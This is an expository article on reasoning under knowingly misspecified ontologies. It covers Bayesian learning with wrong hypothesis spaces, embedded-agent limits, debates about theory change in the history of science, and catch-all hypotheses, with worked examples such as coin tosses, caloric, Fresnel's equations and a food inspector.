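# Reasoning under knowingly misspecified ontologies in humans and AI agents

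## What it means to reason with a model one believes is wrong

An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and states that the agent, whether a person, a scientific community or a computer program, uses to describe the world. An agent reasons under a knowingly misspecified ontology when it expects this set to prove wrong or incomplete but must still use it to form beliefs and act. This happens often. Physicists use general relativity and the standard model of particle physics daily, though they agree that both must ultimately be wrong, not least because the two are incompatible. The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010) give this example in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, and add that every model used in social science is false and that a fairly moderate amount of data is often enough to reject it.

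Philosophers, statisticians, economists and AI researchers have all worked on the problem, mostly by studying what happens to Bayesian reasoning when its assumptions fail, so most of the vocabulary is Bayesian.

### A coin and two hypotheses

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A Bayesian agent assigns a credence to each hypothesis in its hypothesis space, the set of descriptions of the world to which it can assign probability. It learns by conditioning on what it observes. Following Bayes' rule, it multiplies its credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis (the likelihood), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

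Suppose an agent watches a coin tossed many times and considers two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.5 and that it is 0.8. It starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. The first toss lands heads. Multiplying each credence by the chance of heads under that hypothesis gives 0.25 and 0.40, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.65, gives new credences of about 0.38 and 0.62.

If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, the agent's hypothesis space is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the process that generates the data. Economists use the same definition. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) calls a family of models misspecified if it does not contain the true relation between actions and consequences. The space is knowingly misspecified if the agent believes that both hypotheses are false but keeps using them.

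The agent can still update by conditioning in such a case. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, its odds in favour of the fair coin are about 4,700 to 1. The fair-coin hypothesis is false, but it predicts this coin better than its rival does. Predictive error is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with a model instead of the true distribution. With a true chance of heads of 0.6, the loss in natural logarithms is about 0.020 per toss for the model with a chance of 0.5 and 0.105 for the model with a chance of 0.8. Over 100 tosses, the difference of 0.085 per toss produces the odds above. The agent becomes almost certain of the best-fitting model, the one with the smallest divergence, and nothing in its credences indicates that both models are false. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022)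 lists this among the reasons to question the standard theory of learning: agents who regard only one family of distributions as possible never abandon it, however much evidence there is against it.

### What can be missing

The model of this coin is wrong because it omits the true parameter value. This is easy to fix, because an agent that allowed every chance between 0 and 1 would converge on 0.6.

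That agent also fails on a coin that repeats its previous result with probability 0.9. In the long run half the tosses land heads, so an agent that treats the tosses as independent settles on a chance of 0.5 and predicts every toss at even odds, although guessing a repeat of the last result would be right nine times in ten. Its loss is about 0.37 per toss, and no value of its parameter will reduce it. The agent lacks the hypothesis that each toss depends on the one before, but it has all the words it would need to state it ("toss", "heads", "previous"). Gelman and Shalizi describe a real case of this kind from their own work on American elections. Their first model already had the terms "state" and "income", but it let states differ only in how Republican they leaned and assumed that income affected votes equally everywhere. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption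 was wrong. Once they let the effect of income vary by state, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

The hardest failure is a missing concept, as in the caloric theory of heat. In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier attributed heat to a fluid, soon named caloric, whose particles repel one another and whose total quantity never changes. On this theory, tea cools because caloric spreads from where it is dense to where it is thin, and air expands on heating because it has absorbed caloric. An agent with this ontology can be uncertain about many things, such as how much caloric a body holds or how fast it passes through iron. Its hypothesis space may be enormous, but every hypothesis in it is about where a conserved fluid is and where it goes. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon repeatedly does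 not exhaust its capacity to give off heat. In modern thermodynamics heat is energy in transfer, friction generates it, and a body does not contain any. The agent cannot describe this with any distribution of caloric among cannon, drill and water. Because it cannot state the truth in its language, it has no credence in it, not even a credence of zero.

The example simplifies the history. An account of heat as motion already existed in Rumford's time, and many of his contemporaries thought it equivalent to the caloric theory and did not see his cannon-boring experiments as a threat to that theory. The caloric vocabulary lacked a conserved quantity common to heat and mechanical work. Rudolf Clausius showed how to reconcile the two accounts only in 1850, when he replaced the conservation of heat with the conservation of energy.

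Critics have long objected that Bayesianism can cope only with a fixed language, while the language of science regularly changes. Williamson (2003) summarises this objection in *Bayesianism and Language Change* and believes that formal tools can answer it.

### Realizability, and agents inside their world

One might hope to avoid all of these failures by using a hypothesis space that leaves nothing out. Realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis space contains the true process and that the prior gives it non-zero probability. Game theorists call this property a "grain of truth".

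The classical reassurance about Bayesian learning is a theorem that goes back to Joseph Doob in 1949. Under this theorem, an agent's credences will concentrate on the truth with prior probability 1, provided that the truth lies in the support of the prior (roughly, where the prior puts weight) and the data are rich enough for some method to find it. In Gelman and Shalizi's phrase, the truth must be "always already partially believed" before the agent can come to know it. The guarantee is also weaker than it seems, because "prior probability 1" is the agent's own probability. An agent whose prior leaves out the truth still expects to converge on the truth, and gives probability zero to the data on which it will fail.

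One guarantee about prediction holds even without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain it in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems theories of rationality face when the agent is part of its environment. If the agent's prior credence in a hypothesis h is π(h), it gives any sequence of observations at least π(h) times the sequence's probability under h. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of h by at most log(1/π(h)), whatever process produces the data and however long it runs. For the agent with two coin hypotheses, the excess is at most log 2, about 0.69, even over a million tosses. But the bound compares the agent only with its own hypotheses, which may all be poor, and it covers only prediction. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent's credences can still oscillate forever, its probabilities can be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages and hidden variables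 can be far off, and it may misidentify causes.

They also argue that an agent inside the world it reasons about cannot have realizability in the usual sense. A person playing a video game can, in principle, hold the entire game in mind, because the player is not in it. But a robot acting in the physical world is part of that world, so a complete model of the world would have to include a model of the robot as large as the robot itself, along with a model of everything else.

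A short description can generate a very large world, so a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, as Demski and Garrabrant concede. But it could work out their consequences only very approximately, and Bayes' rule needs those consequences to supply the likelihoods. The argument therefore rules out a complete model that the agent can condition on, but not a true description that it can write down and barely use.

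Even idealised agents with unlimited computing power can have misspecified models. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly rational learner, has a prior over all computable environments but is itself uncomputable. This works as long as AIXI stands outside its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains another AIXI, the true environment falls outside the class that AIXI considers, and theorems that assume otherwise no longer apply.

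In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant of AIXI that uses a single prior to predict both its own actions and its observations. They prove that in an environment that just repeats each action back to the agent, there are sequences of actions for which the agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule. The result is limited because an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever pick them itself. Rescaling the prior's predictions so that they sum to 1 also restores learning in deterministic environments. Another repair gives agents access to "reflective oracles" that answer questions about machines of the agents' own kind. This puts the true environment back in the hypothesis space but requires unlimited computation.

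Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive a similar limit for finite agents by a different argument in *The World Is Bigger!* They treat the agent as a finite region of a computational world, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, and prove that the size of its internal state limits its capacity, so it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. They conclude that such an agent does best if it never stops adapting. The capacity limit holds generally, but this conclusion depends on their objective, which rewards an agent for behaviour that it can predict only by continuing to learn. By construction, the objective is zero once learning stops.

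### The zero-probability puzzle

*New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (Vassend, 2018) derives a conflict between the axioms of probability and an agent's knowledge that each of its hypotheses is false. The agent's background knowledge entails the negation of each hypothesis, so the axioms require a credence of 1 in every negation and 0 in every hypothesis. Conditioning cannot change this, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero, and rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero. For example, suppose an agent's only hypotheses are that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 or 0.8, and it is certain that both are false. It then has no basis for predicting the next toss, even if someone asks it to bet.

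Working scientists ignore the prohibition on assigning non-zero probabilities to hypotheses they know to be false. Meteorologists relate a tropical storm's maximum windspeed to its minimum pressure with a simple formula that rests on physically impossible idealisations. Linguists compare family trees in which languages split instantly and have no further contact. Such methods often succeed, and *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) challenges strict subjective Bayesians to explain why, given that the priors express beliefs the statistician does not hold.

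Vassend rejects attaching the credence to the proposition "this hypothesis is the best of the set", even though that proposition may well be true. The hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.5 gives each sequence of tosses a probability, but the statement that 0.5 is the best available value does not, so there is no likelihood to put into Bayes' rule. Vassend prefers to keep the hypotheses unchanged and reinterpret the credence as the probability that the hypothesis is the closest to the truth among those considered. The philosopher Jan Sprenger proposed in 2017 to read it as the probability that the hypothesis would be true if one of the set were. Vassend argues that the two readings translate into each other, since the first needs a ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth and the second a ranking of possible worlds by similarity to the actual one.

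When an agent believes all its models are wrong, its credences about which is closest to the truth depend on what it wants, because its goals determine how closeness is measured. Suppose an engineer fits straight lines to storm data, knowing that windspeed responds only weakly to pressure. If the engineer is building something to withstand storms, closeness depends on the largest error over the range of pressures, and some very steep lines cannot be closest to the truth. If closeness depended instead on the smallest error anywhere in the range, steep lines would deserve more credence than shallow ones, because they are more likely to cross the true curve somewhere.

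Vassend's argument is about priors, and it leaves a gap when the agent conditions on evidence. Conditioning favours the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even if the agent has chosen a different measure of closeness. Suppose the two hypotheses are that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 and that it is 0.8. If the true chance is 0.655, 0.8 is closer in absolute terms, but 0.5 has the smaller divergence, so the agent's credence will move towards 0.5.

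Gelman and Shalizi are less troubled by the puzzle because they don't treat the prior as a belief. They say that most statisticians' real credence in their whole set of models is "not 1 but 0". For them, the prior is a device for keeping estimates stable, and the Bayesian agent is a fiction that the statistician uses and checks from outside. This describes good statistical practice well, but it is less help to an agent that has nobody outside its model to check it and so must both use the model and check it.

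Once credences no longer measure belief in the truth of a hypothesis, the agent faces several other problems. It has to decide how much confidence to reserve for the catch-all hypothesis that every hypothesis it has formulated is false, and how to revise its credences when it thinks of a new possibility. It needs to know what it can learn by conditioning on false models, and whether acting on them will hide the evidence against them. It must choose between actions when it does not trust the probabilities used to rank them. It may eventually have to replace its concepts, and it needs a way to tell a passing anomaly from a reason to do so. If its goals are stated in the old concepts, replacing those concepts can cause an ontological crisis, in which its better model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to what it was trying to achieve.

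## What the history of science says about the replacement of concepts

An agent that expects to replace its concepts needs some idea of how often this happens and how much of the old theory survives. The history of science is the longest record of such replacements. Philosophers mostly use it to argue about scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true and that the unobservable things they posit, such as electrons, exist. Realists argue that the success of science would be a miracle if realism were false. Thomas Kuhn, Larry Laudan and Kyle Stanford each used this history to argue against realism.

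### Kuhn on concepts that do not translate

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described most research as puzzle-solving within a paradigm, a set of concepts, standards and model solutions that a scientific community shares. Researchers tolerate some results that do not fit. If the field's best efforts fail to resolve these anomalies for long enough, some researchers try new frameworks, and the community may eventually adopt one.

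Kuhn argued that successive paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. He held that scientific terms get their meanings as a group, from the way a community uses them to sort things and solve problems, and that a revolution changes how the community sorts things. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, but not the Earth, so "the planets go round the Sun" would have implied that the Sun goes round itself. Kuhn concluded that there is no neutral language in which to compare two paradigms claim by claim, so logic and evidence alone cannot compel scientists to switch. He agreed that later theories solve more puzzles, but he saw no consistent direction in their ontologies.

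Donald Davidson and other critics objected that Kuhn had explained the supposedly untranslatable concepts in modern English. Kuhn replied that a historian can learn an old vocabulary as a second language without having a modern equivalent for every word. If so, incommensurability is a smaller problem for people looking back on a change of concepts than for people before it. A physicist today can explain what Lavoisier meant by caloric, but Lavoisier would have had to invent much of thermodynamics to explain entropy.

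Another reply relies on the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. On this theory, "electricity" refers to whatever causes the effects that led people to introduce the word. Rival theories of electricity then disagree about the same thing, and the later one can describe it more accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* criticizes this account because any term introduced to explain real effects would refer to something. "Caloric" would refer to the motion of molecules, and Lavoisier would have been right that caloric exists.

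### Laudan's successful but false theories

A theory can work well for decades and still describe things that do not exist. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed a dozen theories that were once successful, including the phlogiston theory of combustion, the caloric theory of heat and the theory that light is a wave in an all-pervading ether. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory even implied that the shadow of a circular disc has a bright spot at its centre, which experiment confirmed. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose terms we still think refer to real things, one could find "half a dozen" whose terms do not. He also held that a theory cannot be approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing, and he concluded that a theory's success does not warrant believing it is approximately true.

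Many philosophers have drawn a pessimistic induction from this: most successful theories of the past were false, so most successful theories of the present probably are too. Peter Lewis replied in 2001 that success could be a good sign of truth even with such a record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with numbers. Suppose that every true theory succeeds, that 5% of false ones do, and that only one theory in 50 is true. Of 1,000 theories, 20 are true and successful, while 49 of the 980 false ones are also successful. Success raises the probability of truth from 2% to 29%, yet most successful theories are false. Success is still evidence of truth in this case, but an agent deciding how far to believe its present theory needs to know how probable it is that a successful theory is true. That probability depends on how common true theories are to begin with, and would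 be 95% if half of all theories were true.

Laudan chose his examples to make a point, so they cannot supply the missing proportion. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* notes that projecting a ratio from past theories to present ones requires a random sample. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi tried to draw one by searching the Oxford dictionaries of chemistry and physics and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". The search produced 1,046 entries. Of 40 picked at random, Mizrahi classed 32 as accepted, 5 as debated and 3 as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis).

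The method is better than choosing examples by hand, but the result is weak evidence about how long concepts last. Dictionaries of current chemistry and physics mostly contain terms still in use, although Mizrahi notes that they also include discarded ideas such as phlogiston. Some of the classifications are doubtful. Epigenesis, the gradual formation of an embryo's parts, is still how biologists understand development, and they have long accepted the "jumping genes" that Mizrahi counts as debated. The sample also gives "ion pair" the same weight as "ether", although giving up the ether required far more changes to theory than giving up ion pairs would.

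Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, objects that the examples of abandoned theories are too old. The number of scientific articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. By Fahrbach's estimate, at least 80% of all scientific work has been done since 1950 and at least 95% since 1915, and scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list before then. Theories of light changed at least four times between 1600 and 1915, a period in which scientists published about 3 million articles. If theories still changed at that rate per article, the 6 million articles a year being published by 2009 would bring more than six revolutions annually. Fahrbach argues that the best theories have instead been stable for 50 to 80 years, including the periodic table, the common descent of organisms and the bacterial and viral causes of infectious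 disease.

The philosopher Brad Wray answered that scientists could have made the same argument in 1950 about the theories of the previous 60 years, or in 1890 about those of the 60 years before that, and that many of those theories were later rejected. Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, describes the appeal to growth as a tacit claim that current theories are epistemically privileged. In a later paper, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach defends such a privilege by arguing that today's best theories have had far more predictive success than any refuted theory ever did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly supports this defence. Wray's argument treats science as equally far from the truth at all times, which would make general relativity as likely to be rejected as Aristotle's crystalline spheres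 were.

Fahrbach's argument still has gaps. Laudan's paper includes a more recent case that is not on the famous list. Geology was a successful science between about 1920 and 1960, although most geologists denied that continents move sideways. Fahrbach mentions their later change of view and allows for one or two exceptions. More importantly, Fahrbach leaves fundamental physics off the list of stable theories because it has special problems. Yet the philosopher Mary Hesse argued in 1976 that theories of what the world is fundamentally made of change most radically. The evidence for stability therefore comes mainly from mid-level claims, such as that there were many ice ages. An agent can reasonably expect to keep the concept of a bacterium for much longer than its current account of space and time.

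Neither side has a reliable estimate of how often concepts are replaced. Park (2021) complains in *The Unvirtuous Prediction of the Pessimistic Induction* that pessimists do not say when present theories will be overturned, so nobody can show their prediction to be false. William Newton-Smith did give a timeframe in 1981, writing that any theory will turn out to be false within "say 200 years", but this was a round figure and not an estimate from data.

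### Stanford on theories nobody has thought of

Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that defeating the known rivals to our fundamental scientific theories is not enough to justify believing those theories, because scientists' imagination is limited. The argument concerns eliminative inference, which Konstantinou's seminar handout *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* (2022) defines as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. Such an inference is reliable only if the true theory is likely to be among the candidates. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence of the time supported those alternatives about as well as the theories they held. If today's scientists are no better at this, our fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has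 conceived.

Much of Stanford's evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. In this theory, the parent's body produces the material that shapes the child. According to Stanford, Darwin failed to consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same line of inherited material, a possibility that the evidence of the time did not rule out.

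Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, describes Stanford's argument as combining a version of the claim that data underdetermine theories with a historical argument of the same form as the pessimistic induction. This suggests the reply that if successive theories have much in common, the theories nobody has yet conceived may not be very different from ours. *A conceptual problem for Stanford’s New Induction* objects that the argument lacks a precise definition of which unconceived alternatives are relevant, and that it needs one. Without such a definition, it is hard to count the historical failures or successes.

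Stanford chose cases too, and Mizrahi (2015), in *Historical Inductions*, accuses him of cherry-picking and argues that his cases support an optimistic reading as well as a pessimistic one. On the optimistic reading, somebody did eventually think of the missing theory in each case. This is a good reason to trust science in the long run, but it does not help an agent that must act before anyone has thought of the alternative. The premise that scientists have not become better at thinking of alternatives is also open to dispute. Far more people now look for them, though Stanford has argued in later work that peer review and professional careers make scientists more conservative. His argument is strongest as a warning about fundamental theories, where scientists cannot inspect the candidates directly, and weaker for claims such as that blood circulates, to which few people expect an unconceived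 rival.

### What survives a replacement

Most realists accept that theories get replaced but argue that scientists keep the parts that produced the successes. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed this reply in the 1990s. A standard example is the speed of sound. Newton's calculation came out about 15% too low, and Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected it by assuming that a sound wave heats the air it compresses and that this heat has no time to escape. Laplace thought the heat was latent caloric, a fluid that compression released from the air, but the correction needs only the heating, and physicists still use it without assuming that caloric exists.

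Stanford replied that such verdicts rely on hindsight, because realists use present science to decide both which parts of a past theory were true and which parts were responsible for its success. It is therefore no surprise that the two sets match. Psillos answered that one can identify the source of a success independently. For example, Einstein took it for granted that Newton's law of attraction explained 531 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. He then required general relativity to recover Newton's law as a limiting case and to account for the remaining 43 arcseconds.

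In 2017, Peter Vickers proposed a test that an agent could apply before it has a better theory. A successful prediction gives no reason to believe a hypothesis if the derivation needs only a weaker claim that the hypothesis implies. Laplace could have used this test to notice that the caloric fluid was unnecessary. But an agent can try only the weaker claims that it can formulate. Historians have also continued to find difficult cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two from 2021: Florian Boge's counterexamples, including one from nuclear physics, and Dana Tulodziecki's study of the miasma theory of disease. Vickers himself noticed that the test might go too far, because repeatedly weakening a hypothesis may leave only its mathematical structure.

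#### Fresnel's equations

Structural realists accept that outcome. Henri Poincaré argued in 1900 that theories give us knowledge of the relations between things but not of the things themselves, and that these relations survive when a theory is replaced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 to account for both the success of science and its record of abandoned theories. Both men relied on Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light.

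Suppose that light in air strikes glass at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at a smaller angle t. Let the incoming wave have amplitude 1, the reflected wave R and the transmitted wave T, and let the vibrations be parallel to the surface. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration of the ether. The ether on both sides of the surface must move together, so

1 + R = T.

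The energy that arrives must also equal the energy that leaves. If the ether is denser in glass, in proportion to the square of the refractive index n, this gives

cos i × (1 − R²) = n cos t × T².

Dividing the energy equation by the one for the ether's motion leaves

cos i × (1 − R) = n cos t × T,

and substituting 1 + R for T gives

R = (cos i − n cos t) / (cos i + n cos t).

For glass with n = 1.5 and light arriving at 60 degrees, R is about −0.42. The glass therefore reflects about 18% of the light's energy, and the minus sign means the reflected wave is inverted.

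The modern form of James Clerk Maxwell's theory has no ether, and the amplitudes are those of an electric field. The part of this field that runs along the surface must be the same on both sides, so 1 + R = T. The magnetic field along the surface must match too, which gives cos i × (1 − R) = n cos t × T. Fresnel's formula follows from these two equations, so the prediction is still 18%. Fresnel had correctly described how the amplitudes depend on one another, even though he was wrong about what vibrates.

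The example is unusually clean, as Worrall acknowledged, because an old equation more often survives only as an approximation to a new one. Even here, much is lost. Laudan points out that ether physics also included claims about the ether's density and compressibility, and a theory with no term for the ether cannot assign values to these properties. He would say that the survival of the equations alone is too little for a realist.

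The mathematician Max Newman raised another problem in 1928. Suppose we know only that some relations with a certain formal structure hold in the unobservable world. The same is true of any collection with enough members, because one can always define relations on the members that have that structure. The claim that Fresnel found real structure therefore has to identify the relations physically, for example as relations between the strengths of reflected and incoming light, and doing so brings back some of the theory's content.

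#### Newton's "mass"

Kuhn argued that Newton and Einstein meant different things by "mass", since Newton's mass is conserved and Einstein's can be converted into energy. Hartry Field gave a more exact account in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). Special relativity has two quantities that Newton's "mass" could refer to. One is rest mass, which is the same for every observer. The other is relativistic mass, which is a body's total energy divided by the square of the speed of light. It grows with speed, reaching 1.25 times the rest mass at 60% of the speed of light.

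In Newton's theory, momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same for every observer. No single quantity satisfies both principles in relativity, because momentum is relativistic mass times velocity but only rest mass is the same for every observer. Field argued that Newton's usage does not determine which quantity he meant, and that the word "mass" partially denotes each. On his account, a Newtonian sentence about mass is true if it holds for both quantities, false if it fails for both, and otherwise neither true nor false. "Accelerating a more massive body takes more force" is therefore true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "mass is the same for every observer" are each neither true nor false, but their conjunction is false because it fails for both quantities.

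John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that there is no indeterminacy because Newton's term denotes rest mass. When physicists write relativity in four dimensions, momentum is rest mass times a four-dimensional velocity, so rest mass can fill both roles. Whoever is right, the choice rarely mattered to Newton's successors, because even at the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by only about five parts in a billion. Field's method also depends on having candidates that fit the old term reasonably well, which relativity provides for "mass" but not for "the density of the ether".

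### What an agent may expect

An agent can hold quite different credences in a theory's truth, in its structure and in its predictions. Fahrbach splits the inference from a theory's success to its truth into three steps. The first goes from success so far to success in every test that scientists ever perform, the second from there to correctness about everything observable, tested or not, and the third from there to truth. The probability that the theory is true is the product of the probabilities of these steps. If those are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the agent should give a credence of 0.8 to lasting success but only about 0.65 to truth. The pessimistic induction is an argument against the first step. The formula applies strictly only to exact truth, because an approximately true theory can fail a later test, as Newton's did.

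Credence that a fundamental theory is exactly true should be low. Few realists would disagree, since they claim only approximate truth. Credence that a successor will preserve the theory's main equations, at least as approximations, can be considerably higher, but it should still be well short of certainty. This is because Laudan gives many cases in which later theories dropped their predecessors' laws and mechanisms, and notes that later theories sometimes fail to explain even their predecessors' confirmed predictions.

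We can most safely expect a theory to keep making good predictions of the kinds scientists have already tested. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics for this reason. Fahrbach distinguishes these familiar predictions from novel ones, and reads Stanford as largely accepting that we can infer future success for the familiar ones.

An agent has difficulty knowing where the tested range ends because it describes that range in its current concepts. Caloric theorists could predict the final temperature of a mixture of hot and cold water, and could list the temperatures and substances for which this worked. They had no reason to add that nobody was doing mechanical work on the water, a condition that turned out to matter when Rumford bored his cannon.

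## Reserving probability for theories nobody has formulated

An agent can give some credence to the catch-all hypothesis, that all its present hypotheses are false, even if it cannot describe the theory that will replace its own. This leaves room for what Kyle Stanford calls unconceived alternatives.

Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why science needs room for theories nobody has formulated. Refuting the theory that light is a stream of particles does not prove that light is a wave, since it might be something nobody has imagined. In geometry, by contrast, refuting one of two contradictory theorems proves the other. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony made the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the known theories is true, part of an account of scientific inference called tempered personalism. Personalists let people choose their own prior credences as long as these obey the axioms of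 probability. Shimony added a "tempering condition", which he traces in *Vindication* to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. It requires giving every seriously proposed hypothesis a prior high enough for evidence to lead to its acceptance. An agent that has divided all its credence among the theories it knows has none left for a new one. John Earman (1992) described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all. When somebody formulates a theory, the agent gives it part of the catch-all's probability and leaves its credences in the older theories unchanged.

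### A hypothesis without a likelihood

Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, but the catch-all hypothesis does not supply one. It covers every theory that nobody has formulated, including some that make the evidence certain and others that make it impossible. Its likelihood would be an average over all of them, weighted by their probabilities, but the agent cannot calculate this average because it cannot list the theories.

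*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against food poisoning. She assumes that each dish has a 0.01 chance of carrying Salmonella if the kitchen is careful and a 0.2 chance if it is careless. She tests five dishes with paper strips, and all five strips turn positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a careless one. If she began with a credence of 0.5 in each, her credence that the kitchen is careless is now about 0.9999997.

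Suppose she had instead reserved a prior τ for the catch-all and divided the rest equally. Let x be the unknown probability of five positives if both of her hypotheses are false. Her credence that the kitchen is careless is then

(1 − τ) × 0.5 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ / [(1 − τ) × 0.5 × (3.2 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻¹⁰) + τx].

With τ = 0.01, her credence is still 0.9999997 if x is 0. It is 0.34 if x is 1/32, as it would be if all 32 possible outcomes of five tests were equally likely, and 0.016 if x is 1. With a 1% reserve, her credence can therefore be anywhere between 0.016 and almost 1, depending on x.

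The catch-all matters this much only because the evidence was very improbable under both of her hypotheses. If the first strip had turned positive and the other four negative, that result would have had a probability of about 0.01 given a careful kitchen and 0.08 given a careless one. With the same 1% reserve, her credence in a careless kitchen would then lie between 0.73 and 0.90, whatever the value of x.

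Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, give the general rule that an agent can safely ignore unknown or very implausible theories only if it is certain that none of them explains the evidence, or if at least one known theory makes the evidence reasonably probable. They imagine an urn of 10¹⁵ balls and 26 theories about how it was filled, depending on how many coin flips it took to get heads. Under the first 25 theories, only one ball is marked Z. Under the last, whose prior is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, every ball is. Someone who ignores the last theory and draws a Z will keep a credence of about 0.5 in the first theory, because all the remaining theories made a Z equally unlikely, but the correct credence is less than one in a million. Many surprising scientific discoveries have the same structure, since they are surprising because every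 known theory made them improbable.

### Vocal, silent and hybrid agents

The inspector can still compare the hypotheses she has. The ratio of her credences in a careless and a careful kitchen is 3.2 million to 1 for every value of τ and x, because both credences have the same denominator, which cancels. Wenmackers and Romeijn build their "open-minded Bayesianism" on this fact. They treat a hypothesis as a set of probability functions over possible observations, and define the catch-all as every such function that no explicit hypothesis includes. They describe several ways for an agent to reason with the catch-all.

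A vocal agent writes the catch-all into every calculation but leaves its numbers blank. Let pᵢ be the prior the agent would give hypothesis Hᵢ if its list were complete, and Lᵢ the probability of the evidence E under Hᵢ. The agent gives the catch-all the indefinite prior τ and the indefinite likelihood x, so

P(Hᵢ) = (1 − τ)pᵢ

P(Hᵢ | E) = (1 − τ)pᵢLᵢ / [(1 − τ)Σpⱼ Lⱼ + τx],

where the sum runs over the explicit hypotheses. When somebody formulates a new hypothesis, the agent splits the old reserve between that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all:

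τ = P(H_new) + τ′.

The agent assigns this prior retroactively, as if it had considered the hypothesis before seeing any evidence, then applies Bayes' rule to the evidence it already has. It cannot compute any individual posterior because τ′ and the new catch-all's likelihood are still unspecified, but it can compute the ratio of the posteriors of any two explicit hypotheses.

A silent agent avoids this notation by never mentioning the catch-all. All its credences are conditional on the supposition that one of its explicit hypotheses is true, so they add up to 1 and it updates them in the ordinary way. When a new hypothesis appears, the agent chooses a present credence q for it directly and shrinks the others to make room:

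P_new(Hᵢ) = (1 − q) P_old(Hᵢ).

The inspector might now wonder whether somebody contaminated her strips, which would make every test come out positive. As a silent agent, she could give this idea a credence of 0.5 or 0.01, and the rule would not require her to consider how well it fits the five results. Wenmackers and Romeijn think this gives her too much freedom.

They therefore recommend a hybrid. The agent stays silent while evidence comes in and becomes vocal only when a new hypothesis appears. It gives that hypothesis a prior r taken from the catch-all, leaving τ′ = τ − r. Conditional on the enlarged list containing the truth, the new hypothesis has a prior of r / (1 − τ′), and the agent scales the other priors down proportionally. It then recomputes every posterior from the old evidence and falls silent again. They compare the silent phases to Kuhn's normal science and the vocal phases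 to his revolutions.

Suppose the inspector settles on equal priors of one third. Contaminated strips make five positives certain, so the three likelihoods are 10⁻¹⁰, 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1. Since the priors are equal, each posterior is the likelihood divided by the sum of all three:

| Hypothesis | Chance of a positive strip | Probability of five positives | Posterior before the new idea | Posterior after it |
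|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000003 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Careless kitchen | 0.2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9999997 | 0.0003 |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | 1 | none | 0.9997 |

The equal priors give a lot of weight to a suspicion that occurred to her only after the tests, but a lower prior changes the result little. With a prior of 0.01 for contaminated strips, and the rest divided equally between the other two hypotheses, the posterior is still 0.98.

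When these agents add a new hypothesis, they all keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones fixed, a rule known as reverse Bayesianism. The inspector considers a careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one both before and after she thinks of the strips.

### Old evidence for new theories

The inspector collected no new data between the last two columns of the table, yet the five old results became strong evidence for a hypothesis she had just thought of. Scientists often argue this way. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein accounted for it in 1915, but physicists still counted it as evidence for general relativity.

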